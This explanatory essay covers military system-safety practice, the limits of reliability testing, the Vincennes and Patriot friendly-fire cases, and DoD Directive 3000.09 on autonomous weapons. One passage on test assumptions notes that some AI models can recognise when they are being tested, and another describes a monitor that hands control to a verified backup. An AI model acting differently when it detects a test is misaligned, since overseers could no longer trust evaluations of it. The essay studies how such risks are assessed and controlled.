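A reliability figure can count a drone that fails to start and a drone that explodes beside its crew as one failure each. To assess dangers to people, equipment and the environment, engineers use the Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*. They list the hazards, then judge how severe an accident each could cause and how probable that accident is. A matrix, reproduced here from an NDIA conference briefing, combines the two judgements into a level of risk.

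| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose the drone's launch motor could ignite while soldiers are loading it. This could kill someone, so the severity is catastrophic. If engineers judge the probability to be remote, the risk is serious. They might add a switch that disconnects the motor until the crew has moved away, and then judge the accident improbable. The risk would then fall to medium. It could fall further only if they eliminated the hazard, which has a separate category in the standard.

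Under the standard, engineers should first try to eliminate hazards. Where they can't, according to AcqNotes' *System Safety*, they should reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". Someone must then accept the remaining risk. *MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012) lists this acceptance among the eight elements of the process, and since 2007 the department has required it before anyone exposes people or equipment to the hazard. In practice, a "safe" weapon is one whose remaining risks an authorised official has seen and accepted. No useful weapon is free of danger, but the procedure at least makes someone answerable for the decision.

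The probability is the weak point. In the previous edition of the standard, "improbable" meant less than one in a million for an individual item. An NDIA briefing traced this figure to the munitions world, where it had seemed out of reach, hence the phrase "not one in a million". By the zero-failure formula, showing a probability that low at 95 percent confidence would take about three million trials without an accident, so engineers have to rely on component data, analysis and judgement. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis on the matrix, proposes replacing the probability with a measure of how well the precautions against each hazard work.

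### Software that has to work almost every time

Software doesn't wear out. A design mistake is there from the start and causes a failure only when a particular input arrives. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would need to show that software was reliable enough for uses such as aircraft control.

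If the target is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission, or about one failure every 10 billion hours, a single copy that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too little data for a firm conclusion.

Butler and Finelli then considered two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and use the trend to predict the reliability of the final program. For one program from an earlier experiment, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

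The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program, which vote on each output. Suppose each version fails once in a million executions, and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the system has roughly a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. If programmers tend to make the same mistakes, however, that chance could be as high as one in a hundred. Knight and Leveson had already run 27 versions of a program on a million test inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Even an experiment that found no shared failures would not show that the system meets its reliability target, because shared failures too rare to appear in the test could still be common enough to make the system miss it.

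Slow systems are an exception. If software receives one input a day in service, and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. But flight-control software typically handles ten or more inputs a second.

Testing alone cannot show that such software is reliable enough, but this does not mean the software is unreliable. Engineers can also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Butler and Finelli thought that any choice between formal verification and voting programs would have to depend on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also found that the levels of reliability anyone could scientifically claim were relatively modest. The army can still test whether its drone hits 80 percent of its targets, but it could not rule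 out a very rare and disastrous error the same way.

### Four assumptions behind a test claim

To get from results in a test to a claim about use, testers have to make four assumptions that the statistics do not supply.

The first assumption is that trials resemble real use. If this is false, the army gets an accurate answer about the wrong conditions, and more trials of the same kind only make that answer more precise. The length of a test can matter as much as its location. The National Research Council panel cited new military systems that developed problems such as corrosion after their operational tests had ended. Testers can correct for a difference like this if they know about it.

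The second assumption is that the system tested is the system fielded. DOT&E gives its opinion on the "items or components actually tested", in the wording quoted by Defense Acquisition University. If the contractor then changes the drone's engine or software, the test results are for a different machine, and somebody has to judge whether the change matters. The effect of a change is hard to predict, even when the change is an improvement. A new family of Army trucks failed to meet its reliability requirements in 1993, and engineers worked on fixing them. When the trucks passed in 1995, they were significantly more reliable than the Army's models had predicted, which gave the panel doubts about the models. Both assumptions are harder to rely on for weapons that learn from data, because their behavior depends on the examples they learned from and can change when engineers retrain them.

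The third assumption is that testers can score outcomes against a requirement, since otherwise they have no successes and failures to count. In a test of a Navy command system, testers and designers disagreed about whether the failure of a critical workstation was a critical fault if operators could switch to another within three minutes. The Army's rules for the Longbow settled a similar question in advance by not counting a malfunction as a mission failure if the crew found it before take-off and repaired it within 15 minutes. Agreed definitions can resolve such disputes, but they are less help with a goal that nobody intended the system to have, because nobody will have written a requirement about it.

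The fourth assumption is that the system behaves the same when tested as when used. If it does not, even a perfect record shows only how it behaves in tests, however many trials the testers run. More realistic tests would help only if they removed every clue that the system could use to tell a test from real use. For ordinary hardware, this assumption is so safe that testers rarely write it down, though they do worry about the crews. The National Research Council panel noted that crews learn how to succeed in a test as they become familiar with it, and that an exceptionally skilled "golden crew" shows the upper limit of a weapon's performance rather than what commanders should expect. Unlike ordinary hardware such as the Sergeant York's turret motor, some AI models can recognise when they are being tested.

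## Aegis, Patriot and the first worries about autonomy, 1988 to 2012

Two air-defence systems, Aegis and Patriot, exposed problems with the first of these assumptions, that trials resemble real use, long before any weapon could recognise a test. Aegis protects Navy ships, and Patriot protects troops and bases on land. Both combine radar, computers and missiles, and *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) gives them as examples of weapons with modes that leave different amounts of the work to the computer. Crews using these systems shot down an airliner and two friendly aircraft, and in each case most of the equipment worked as its designers had intended.

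### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first described a fast aircraft diving outside the usual air corridor. The official investigation contradicted this account, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, could check the crew's memories against tapes of the ship's radar data. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight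 655* (1988), the airliner climbed steadily to 13,500 feet and stayed inside its airway. It sent only the kind of identification code that airliners use, which military aircraft can also send.

The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The mistake began with the ship's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query and reads an aircraft's reply code. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, and the equipment was set to receive replies from that distance. The reception window did not follow the target automatically, so it stayed over the airport for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, and a military aircraft on the ground probably answered. The operator saw a code that intelligence had linked to F-14s and announced one. A colleague then added the label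 "F-14" to the commanders' large screen. The main Aegis computer never matched that code to the airliner.

When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously bends new information to fit. Fogarty also allowed for a simpler slip, such as reading out the distance when others expected the altitude. The large screen could not show altitude, so anyone checking it had to read a smaller display. The officer advising the captain on air threats had one in front of him but passed on the report without looking. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

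Captain Will Rogers was watching the gunboats. He had first planned to fire at the aircraft when it was 20 nautical miles away, but held off because it was giving off no radar signals. He decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat. One of his crew had called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. On the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, the captain saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged that it was no threat to his ship.

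Fogarty concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed", and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Crowe added that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Both defences suggest a fault in what the Navy had asked for. Its tools for telling friend from foe were meant mainly for the open ocean, where a crew has more time to study an approaching aircraft. In the Gulf, a ship could fire faster than its crew could work out what they were firing at. The design also included the screen that did not show altitude and the window that an operator had to move by hand, which made it easier for a crew to make mistakes in battle.

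Fogarty recommended that the Navy reconsider the screen and find a way to make the window follow its target. He also wanted more realistic training, in which some target drones would fly like airliners close to simulated attackers. The Vincennes had missed two of the usual pre-deployment exercises because the Navy sent it to the Gulf early.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought that, without the F-14 label, the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile" because it was heading for the ship and not answering warnings. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. American officers were judging other American officers, and they found no negligence and put much of the blame on Iran. The technical findings deserve more confidence because they rest on the recordings.

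### Patriot in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot was assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) judged it a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

The first friendly aircraft lost was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's computer classified objects the radar detected by their flight path and other features, including whether they answered an IFF query. The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many types from around the world, and the Tornado met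 them as it began to descend towards its base.

The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply, but the computer had already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria, so this was hardly an independent check. They had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

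Identification had failed both in the aircraft and at the battery. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted queries but lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, though people still made the decision to fire.

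In early April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The Patriot system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the fighter's pilot bombed the system's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

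The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and noted that the Army trained operators to trust the software. The board thought this would make sense under heavy missile attack, when people could not keep up. In Iraq, however, the nine missile engagements took place among some 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

That ratio changes how far a crew should trust the same software. Suppose it recognises every real missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. In a war with 900 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, it would raise about 900 true alarms and one false one, so a crew that trusted every alarm would almost always be right. With nine missiles and 41,000 flights, it would raise nine true alarms and about 41 false ones, so about four alarms in five would be wrong. These error rates are invented,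 but they show how a system can do very well in trials with many missiles and still be dangerous when almost everything in the air is friendly.

The board's public summary does not compare Patriot with its specification. Still, the computer applied its criteria correctly to the Tornado. The British inquiry objected to the criteria themselves, which it said should have been narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also criticised the rules for firing in self-defence and the crew's training, which had not focused on Iraqi threats or false alarms.

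The encrypted IFF system is a different case, because it performed very poorly. The Defense Science Board called this "not exactly a surprise", since many training exercises had exposed the same weakness, and was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it. Realistic trials had revealed the problem, but the department had not acted on the results. The board also wanted Patriot's operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

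### Failure without a broken part

Neither equipment failure nor operator failure describes these cases well, though people usually attribute such accidents to one or the other. Time's headline as the Vincennes findings leaked, *Blaming Men Not Machines*, reflected that habit. The Vincennes sailors made mistakes, but their displays made those mistakes easy to miss. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules of engagement and its training.

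The Vincennes crew believed one another over accurate data from their computer, while the Patriot crew believed a computer that was wrong. An order to trust the computer more might have saved the airliner, but it would not have saved the Tornado. Operators need to know when the computer is likely to be right, and their ability to judge that depends on what the display shows, how they have trained and how long they have to think.

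Failure therefore came to include cases where people and machines each did roughly what their designers or trainers expected but worked badly together. This broader definition suited operational testing, which already used typical troops and judged the whole unit. It also made testing harder, because a test with well-rested operators and few friendly aircraft would probably miss such failures.

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) linked deaths from friendly fire to new kinds of failure that come with more autonomous weapons, citing Hawley and Mares's research on Patriot. It warned that designers often divide work between computer and operator without thinking through the consequences, and that people may later blame the resulting failures on "human error".

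### More states than anyone can test

By then the Pentagon wanted its systems to be much more autonomous. The US Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2010), a study by its chief scientist, Werner Dahm, set out research priorities for the next two decades. Dahm saw autonomous systems as the greatest opportunity, because they could save money on staff and act faster than an enemy who relied on human decisions. He named verification and validation as a main obstacle. He thought engineers could already build highly autonomous systems but could certify them only for fairly trivial uses, and might need a decade or more to find a way to certify them for others. He also worried that adversaries would field such systems without certifying them.

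His reason is known as state explosion. A state is one combination of all the conditions that can affect what a system does next. Suppose the radar-hunting drone's software responds to ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is dark, whether satellite navigation works and whether the target's radar is on. Each condition doubles the number of possible states, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

| Yes-or-no conditions | Combinations | Time to test all, at one a second |
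|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | about 1 million | 12 days |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 34 years |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years |

Forty conditions is very few for a machine with a camera, and this count ignores memory. If the drone's next move depends on its last ten readings of ten conditions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A simulator that ran a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. Dahm concluded that testers could never cover more than an insignificant fraction of the possible inputs to a highly adaptive system. In a talk reported in Edwards Air Force Base's *Chief scientist describes future technology*, he called such a system "essentially a near infinite system".

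How much the count matters depends on how smoothly a system responds to change. Physical systems usually respond smoothly, so testers have never needed to fly an aircraft in every possible wind. A wing that holds at 400 and 500 kilometres an hour will very probably hold at 450. In software, a single changed input can send a program down a different branch, so even a good sample of tests is weaker evidence about the untested combinations. Mathematical proof can cover many states at once, but only for properties that engineers can state precisely.

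Engineers can also avoid testing everything by limiting what the complicated software can do. The Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Test & Evaluation, Validation & Verification*, a Pentagon web page, describes a monitor that switches control to a simpler backup if the system goes outside set limits. Engineers can verify the backup by traditional methods. On the drone, the monitor might check the boundary of the search area, and the backup might fly the drone home. This works well for a boundary, which is easy to define and measure. It would have done little for the Tornado, because a monitor with the same radar data and the same missing IFF reply would have been no better at identifying the target as friendly.

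### The concerns behind the 2012 directive

While the Air Force worried about weapons it could not certify, the armed services were already using autonomous functions that had not been formally tested. The Defense Science Board found that the services had rushed unmanned systems to the recent wars, and that troops often first learned to use them in combat.

The Pentagon had asked the board to look for opportunities to use autonomy more aggressively, as its co-chairs, Murphy and Shields (2012), explained in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*. The board concluded that the services underused proven functions such as automatic landing, partly because commanders and operators did not trust the systems to work as intended in every situation. It also described many existing designs as brittle, meaning that they worked well in the situations their designers expected and badly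 in others.

The board recommended new methods of developmental and operational testing for autonomy, and training to build operators' trust. But the Army had trained its Patriot crews to trust the system, and they had trusted it too much, so more trust would help only where test results justified it.

The board also wanted the department to stop ranking systems by "levels of autonomy". A computer can handle a system's navigation while a person chooses the target, and this split can change during a mission. A single level for the whole system does not show who is checking what, which was the question that had mattered on the Vincennes.

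The board's report came out in July 2012. On 21 November the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomy in weapons, which a working group led by Scharre had drafted. Its stated aim, the Federation of American Scientists reported that month, was to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. The term covers force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target, whatever the cause, so it would include the shooting down of Iran Air 655 and the Tornado.

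The directive's list of possible causes shows how far the idea of failure had widened since 1988. It includes malfunctions and coding errors, but also human error, breakdowns in the interaction between people and machines, poor communications, and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Any one item would be hard to trace to a particular accident, but the Vincennes and Patriot inquiries had between them documented most of these. The list also includes enemy action, such as jamming, decoys and cyber attacks.

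The drafters also worried about what would happen after a failure. By Scharre's account, the 2012 directive kept some defensive weapons close to people who could physically shut them down if they malfunctioned. He says the deep learning revolution began that same year, as software started to learn complicated tasks from large sets of examples. The accidents and studies that preceded the directive mostly concerned software whose rules people had written.

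## What Directive 3000.09 requires of an autonomous weapon

The 2012 directive lasted ten years with small changes. On 25 January 2023 the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, replaced it with *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The new directive sets conditions for designing, testing, approving and using weapons with autonomous functions. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office behind the update, told reporters that it does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

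The broadest condition is that a weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A person does not have to approve every shot. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who reads the condition as allowing a person to assess the surroundings, decide to deploy the weapon and then let it operate by itself. An officer who checks a valley for civilian traffic and then launches the radar-hunting drone has used judgment before the drone finds anything to attack.

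### What the tests have to show

Testing, together with training and doctrine, must provide "sufficient confidence" of three things. First, the weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The drone therefore needs trials against crews who have learned to switch off their radars when they hear an engine. Second, the weapon will finish its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commanders intend, and will break off or consult an operator if it can't. The drone has 40 minutes and 100 square kilometres, so testers would want to see what it does when its time runs out, or when the truck it is chasing leaves the area. Third, the weapon is robust enough to keep failures rare and limit the harm they do.

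The Department of Defense defines a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality" or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The causes it names include human error, coding errors and jamming, all of which appear in the 2012 text, along with spoofing (feeding the weapon false signals) and enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain.

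The directive's list of causes of failure is open-ended. It does not mention flawed training data or goals acquired in training, though "as intended" might cover them. The word "perceived" means that operators' beliefs also count. An operator who wrongly thinks the drone is lost may call off a good attack.

An unintended engagement is an attack on "persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". The term also covers "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", judged by the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. A drone that destroys the intended truck in a crowded market may therefore have carried out an unintended engagement, even though it identified its target correctly.

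A drone that never attacked would never hit the wrong target, but the department does not want safety on those terms. Minimising failure, in its definition, means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Suppose the drone's software has a cautious setting that hits 65 percent of radar vehicles and makes one wrong attack in 2,000 flights. A bolder setting hits 85 percent and makes one wrong attack in 250. The army requires 80 percent hits and tolerates one wrong attack in 200 flights, so only the bolder setting qualifies, although it is eight times as likely to hit something else. (These figures are invented too.)

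### The testing rules

The testing rules in Section 3 of the directive apply however the service buys the weapon and whether or not DOT&E, the independent test office, oversees it. Even a cheap drone bought in a hurry must go through verification, validation, developmental testing and operational testing, including repeated tests of its defences against cyber attack.

Testers must also carry out "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The Department of Defense does not define this phrase, but emergent behaviour usually means behaviour that nobody programmed and that arises when a system's parts, or several systems, interact. Suppose two drones share a search area and each steers away from the other to avoid a collision. They might drift towards the edge of the area, though neither is programmed to do so. Testers would not see this drift if they flew the drones one at a time.

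Nobody can set a pass mark for unanticipated behaviour. Testers can still search the flight records for anything the specification doesn't explain, and the rule gives them a reason to do so. But Section 3 doesn't specify how thoroughly they should search or what kind of discovery should stop a weapon.

For weapons that contain AI, testers must check that the AI is "robust according to design requirements" and that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new data. The second check is unusual because it concerns how quickly people can correct the weapon rather than how well it works today. If the enemy starts hiding antennas under netting, a drone that engineers can retrain in three days is more useful than one that takes three months.

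After the first full operational test, the services must, as DOT&E directs, collect data on the weapon and test later changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. The rules describe such changes in terms of "operating states". The drone might have seven: launch, transit, search, track, attack, abort and return. A state transition matrix shows which states can lead to which, with 49 entries for seven states. If engineers add an eighth state, in which the drone circles until a silent radar switches on again, the matrix grows to 64 entries. Testers would have to study how the drone behaves while it waits. If it could now go straight from waiting to attacking, DOT&E might order a new operational test of the whole weapon.

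These rules address the assumption that the fielded system is the same as the one tested. They suit software with documented states. They are harder to apply to a retrained image classifier, because retraining can change how a drone recognises trucks without changing its states or matrix. For that case, the directive relies on its general requirement to retest after changes and on monitoring by the service that owns the weapon.

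### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The commitment was stronger in the 2012 text, under which testing and training would "ensure" that weapons met the department's conditions. Scharre pointed out in his comparison of the two versions that the wording is now "provide sufficient confidence."

The newer wording is closer to what testing can do. It takes 322 flights without a wrong attack to show, at 80 percent confidence, that the drone stays within its limit, and no number of flights could ensure it. But someone has to decide how much confidence is sufficient, and the Department of Defense gives no figure. It ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a drone with a large warhead should face harder tests than one with a small warhead. It also made minimum thresholds of risk and reliability a research priority, which suggests that it did not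 yet have them in 2023. The directive still uses "ensure" in one place, where it says the Section 3 tests are meant to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

Most of the other changes are smaller. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which FAS quoted, referred to "a human operator", and the new one refers to "an operator". The glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is much the same. The 2012 text limited attacks by time, and the new text also limits them by geography. The new text also adds rules for AI and a working group to help with reviews.

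The working group met a practical need. Scharre told Breaking Defense that before the update, people with a weapon to submit did not necessarily know whom to approach or how to start. Horowitz called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", and said the department had reissued the directive because its rules require it to renew, update or cancel directives every ten years. His description of the changes is fair for the overall structure, which still has two reviews, a set of exemptions and a waiver, but it understates the change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" and the addition of AI.

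### The AI principles

The AI rules include five ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020, which require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The rules apply only to weapons that contain AI, and *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes an official who expected that some autonomous weapons would not contain any.

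The "Reliable" and "Governable" principles bear most directly on testing. Under "Reliable", AI capabilities "will have explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test and assure their "safety, security, and effectiveness" "within those defined uses across their entire life cycles". Performance can be assured in this way only if someone can define the uses, which is straightforward for a drone that targets five types of radar vehicle.

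The "Governable" principle commits the department to building AI systems that do their intended jobs and can notice and prevent harmful effects nobody planned. It also requires a way to shut down fielded systems that show "unintended behavior". The last requirement provides for problems that get past the tests. When the enemy jams the drone's radio link, however, its operators cannot switch it off, so the drone has to detect its own errors. It can easily detect that it has crossed a boundary, but to detect that it has chosen the wrong truck, it would need better information than it had when it chose.

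Under the directive, the department's AI office and the undersecretary for research and engineering must turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements". The principles thus become additional items for testers to score.

### Weapons that need no senior approval

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. Suppose the army removes the drone's warhead and has it radio the positions of radar vehicles to an artillery battery. The directive would no longer cover the drone, but if the drone mistook a fuel tanker for a radar truck, the tanker's driver would be in just as much danger. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the chain of software and sensors leading to an attack should itself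 count as a weapon system.

Other weapons come under the directive and its testing rules but do not need approval from senior officials. There are four such groups:

| Exempt from senior review | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | A missile that homes in on a ship its crew has chosen |
| Supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles |
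| Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels | A gun on an uncrewed patrol boat that shoots down drones |
| Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | A jammer that picks which radars to disrupt |

The defensive weapons may target only equipment, not people. The 2012 rules kept some of them close to people who could shut them down, but the 2023 rules also allow a networked weapon to defend a base from another location. Aegis and Patriot would probably qualify for exemption when they defend ships and bases against missiles, so the systems whose accidents did much to shape the directive could avoid its most demanding procedure. The department presumably exempts defensive weapons because a crew under missile attack may have only seconds to respond.

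The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends partly on how soldiers use them. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may choose a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks, but a general class or model of target does not count as a group. If a unit has just located three radar trucks and sends a drone after those three, the drone seems to count as semi-autonomous. If the unit sends the same drone to find any vehicle of five listed types, it is an autonomous weapon. Some homing missiles qualify as semi-autonomous only because their crews follow tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when it turns on.

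The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously, so the drone would need review even if it sometimes flew the easier mission. But whether it is exempt still depends heavily on what its developers say they intend. Officials must document any decision that a weapon is exempt. The working group will advise on whether a weapon needs review only when a service or agency asks. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the definitions need an update.

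### Taking the drone through the review

The radar-hunting drone is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies around an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. Because it chooses its own targets and isn't defending anything, it needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking officer in the armed forces, must approve it both times. The third official is the undersecretary for research and engineering in the first review and the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

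All three officials must verify the same conditions, but their jobs suggest what each would look at most closely.

Before development, the drone exists mainly as a design and a few early versions. The undersecretary for policy would want to know what else it might hit. The developers could list lookalikes, such as the weather service's truck, explain what the drone does when it is unsure, and map the kinds of area where the army plans to use it. The department's general counsel coordinates a preliminary legal review, which has to be complete by this stage.

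The research undersecretary would concentrate on the design and the test plan. Evidence on the design would include a hazard analysis and an account of what happens when jamming cuts off satellite navigation. The plan might propose 322 flights to check that the weapon stays within its limit on wrong attacks. If the army could afford only 60 flights with real aircraft, the undersecretary would want to know how the developers planned to replace the other 262 and why anyone should trust their simulator.

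The vice chairman would probably ask about command. If an officer launched the drone at noon and it attacked at 12:35, a column of refugees could have entered the valley in between. The vice chairman would want to know what the officer could see during those 35 minutes and whether a recall order would get through.

If all three approve, development goes ahead. By the second review, the officials need results, not just promises about the design. The results for the policy undersecretary would include every attack on a wrong target in the trials, the final legal review, and any change to the target list since the first approval. The vice chairman would look at how ordinary artillery soldiers had performed, including whether they understood the display and called off attacks when they should have.

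The acquisition undersecretary would want proof that the factory's drones match the ones tested, and a demonstration that they can be reprogrammed quickly. Testers might mount a listed radar on an unfamiliar truck, watch the drone ignore it, and time how long engineers take to retrain and recheck the software. The army would also need a plan to monitor for changes in the drone's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.

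The directive requires all this evidence but sets no pass mark. Before fielding, the officials must verify that tests assess the weapon's reliability, effectiveness and suitability under realistic conditions. They decide how good the results have to be, guided by the drone's requirements and the general standard of sufficient confidence.

The choice of officials is also odd, given the old argument that weapons should be judged independently. The two undersecretaries who take turns in the review are responsible for developing and buying weapons. DOT&E, which Congress created because it did not trust developers and buyers to judge their own weapons, has a seat on the working group but no vote on approval. It can still evaluate the weapons it oversees, and the policy undersecretary and the vice chairman provide some outside scrutiny. All members of the working group must be government employees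 or serving members of the armed forces, which excludes manufacturers.

A later version of the drone needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Moving the drone from desert to city would probably count as a substantial difference, but adding a sixth type of radar truck to its targets might not. The army also cannot avoid the second review by calling its drones prototypes, because fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however the army bought it. Experiments and exercises do not count as fielding.

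The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the four officials involved requests it. The testing rules still apply. But a weapon needed urgently is likely to have had little time for testing, and the waiver removes the reviews in which officials would have asked to see the results.

### A review that nobody outside can count

The public does not know how often officials have used the review. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department was always evaluating which reviews potential systems needed, but could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" on the subject. Yet the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to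 DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* had presented the 2023 text as evidence of its commitment to being a "transparent global leader".

There are good reasons to keep details of individual weapons secret, because an enemy who knew how the drone picks its targets could build better decoys. A yearly total would reveal much less, but it would be hard to interpret. A low number could mean that the services had few autonomous weapons, that they had classified most as semi-autonomous, or, before 2023, that they did not know how to request a review.

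Critics also say the directive is vague. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. Horowitz said the 2023 update aimed to give people inside and outside the Pentagon a common understanding of the directive, but the directive's glossary still doesn't define the phrase. A looser term has some use, because a gun that must stop a missile in seconds and a drone that searches for 40 minutes need different kinds of supervision. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a weapon has broken the rule.

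Congress has dealt with the secrecy by requiring the Pentagon to report to its defence committees. Basumallik and colleagues trace three provisions in successive annual defence acts:

| Act for fiscal year | What the committees receive |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, with the reasons |
| 2025 | Yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those that received waivers |
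| 2026 | A written notice within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration |

The waiver notice must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues see a gap in the rule, because the Pentagon does not have to report when it extends a waiver beyond the expected date. They propose that the Pentagon update the committees whenever that happens, and regularly for waivers with no end date.

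### The order to rewrite it

In NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump pressed the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. He also gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year to keep up with changes in AI. Under the old ten-year cycle, a weapon could go from design to fielding under a single version of the rules. With annual reviews of the directive, a drone that takes five years to develop might have to meet a different standard at its second review than at its first.

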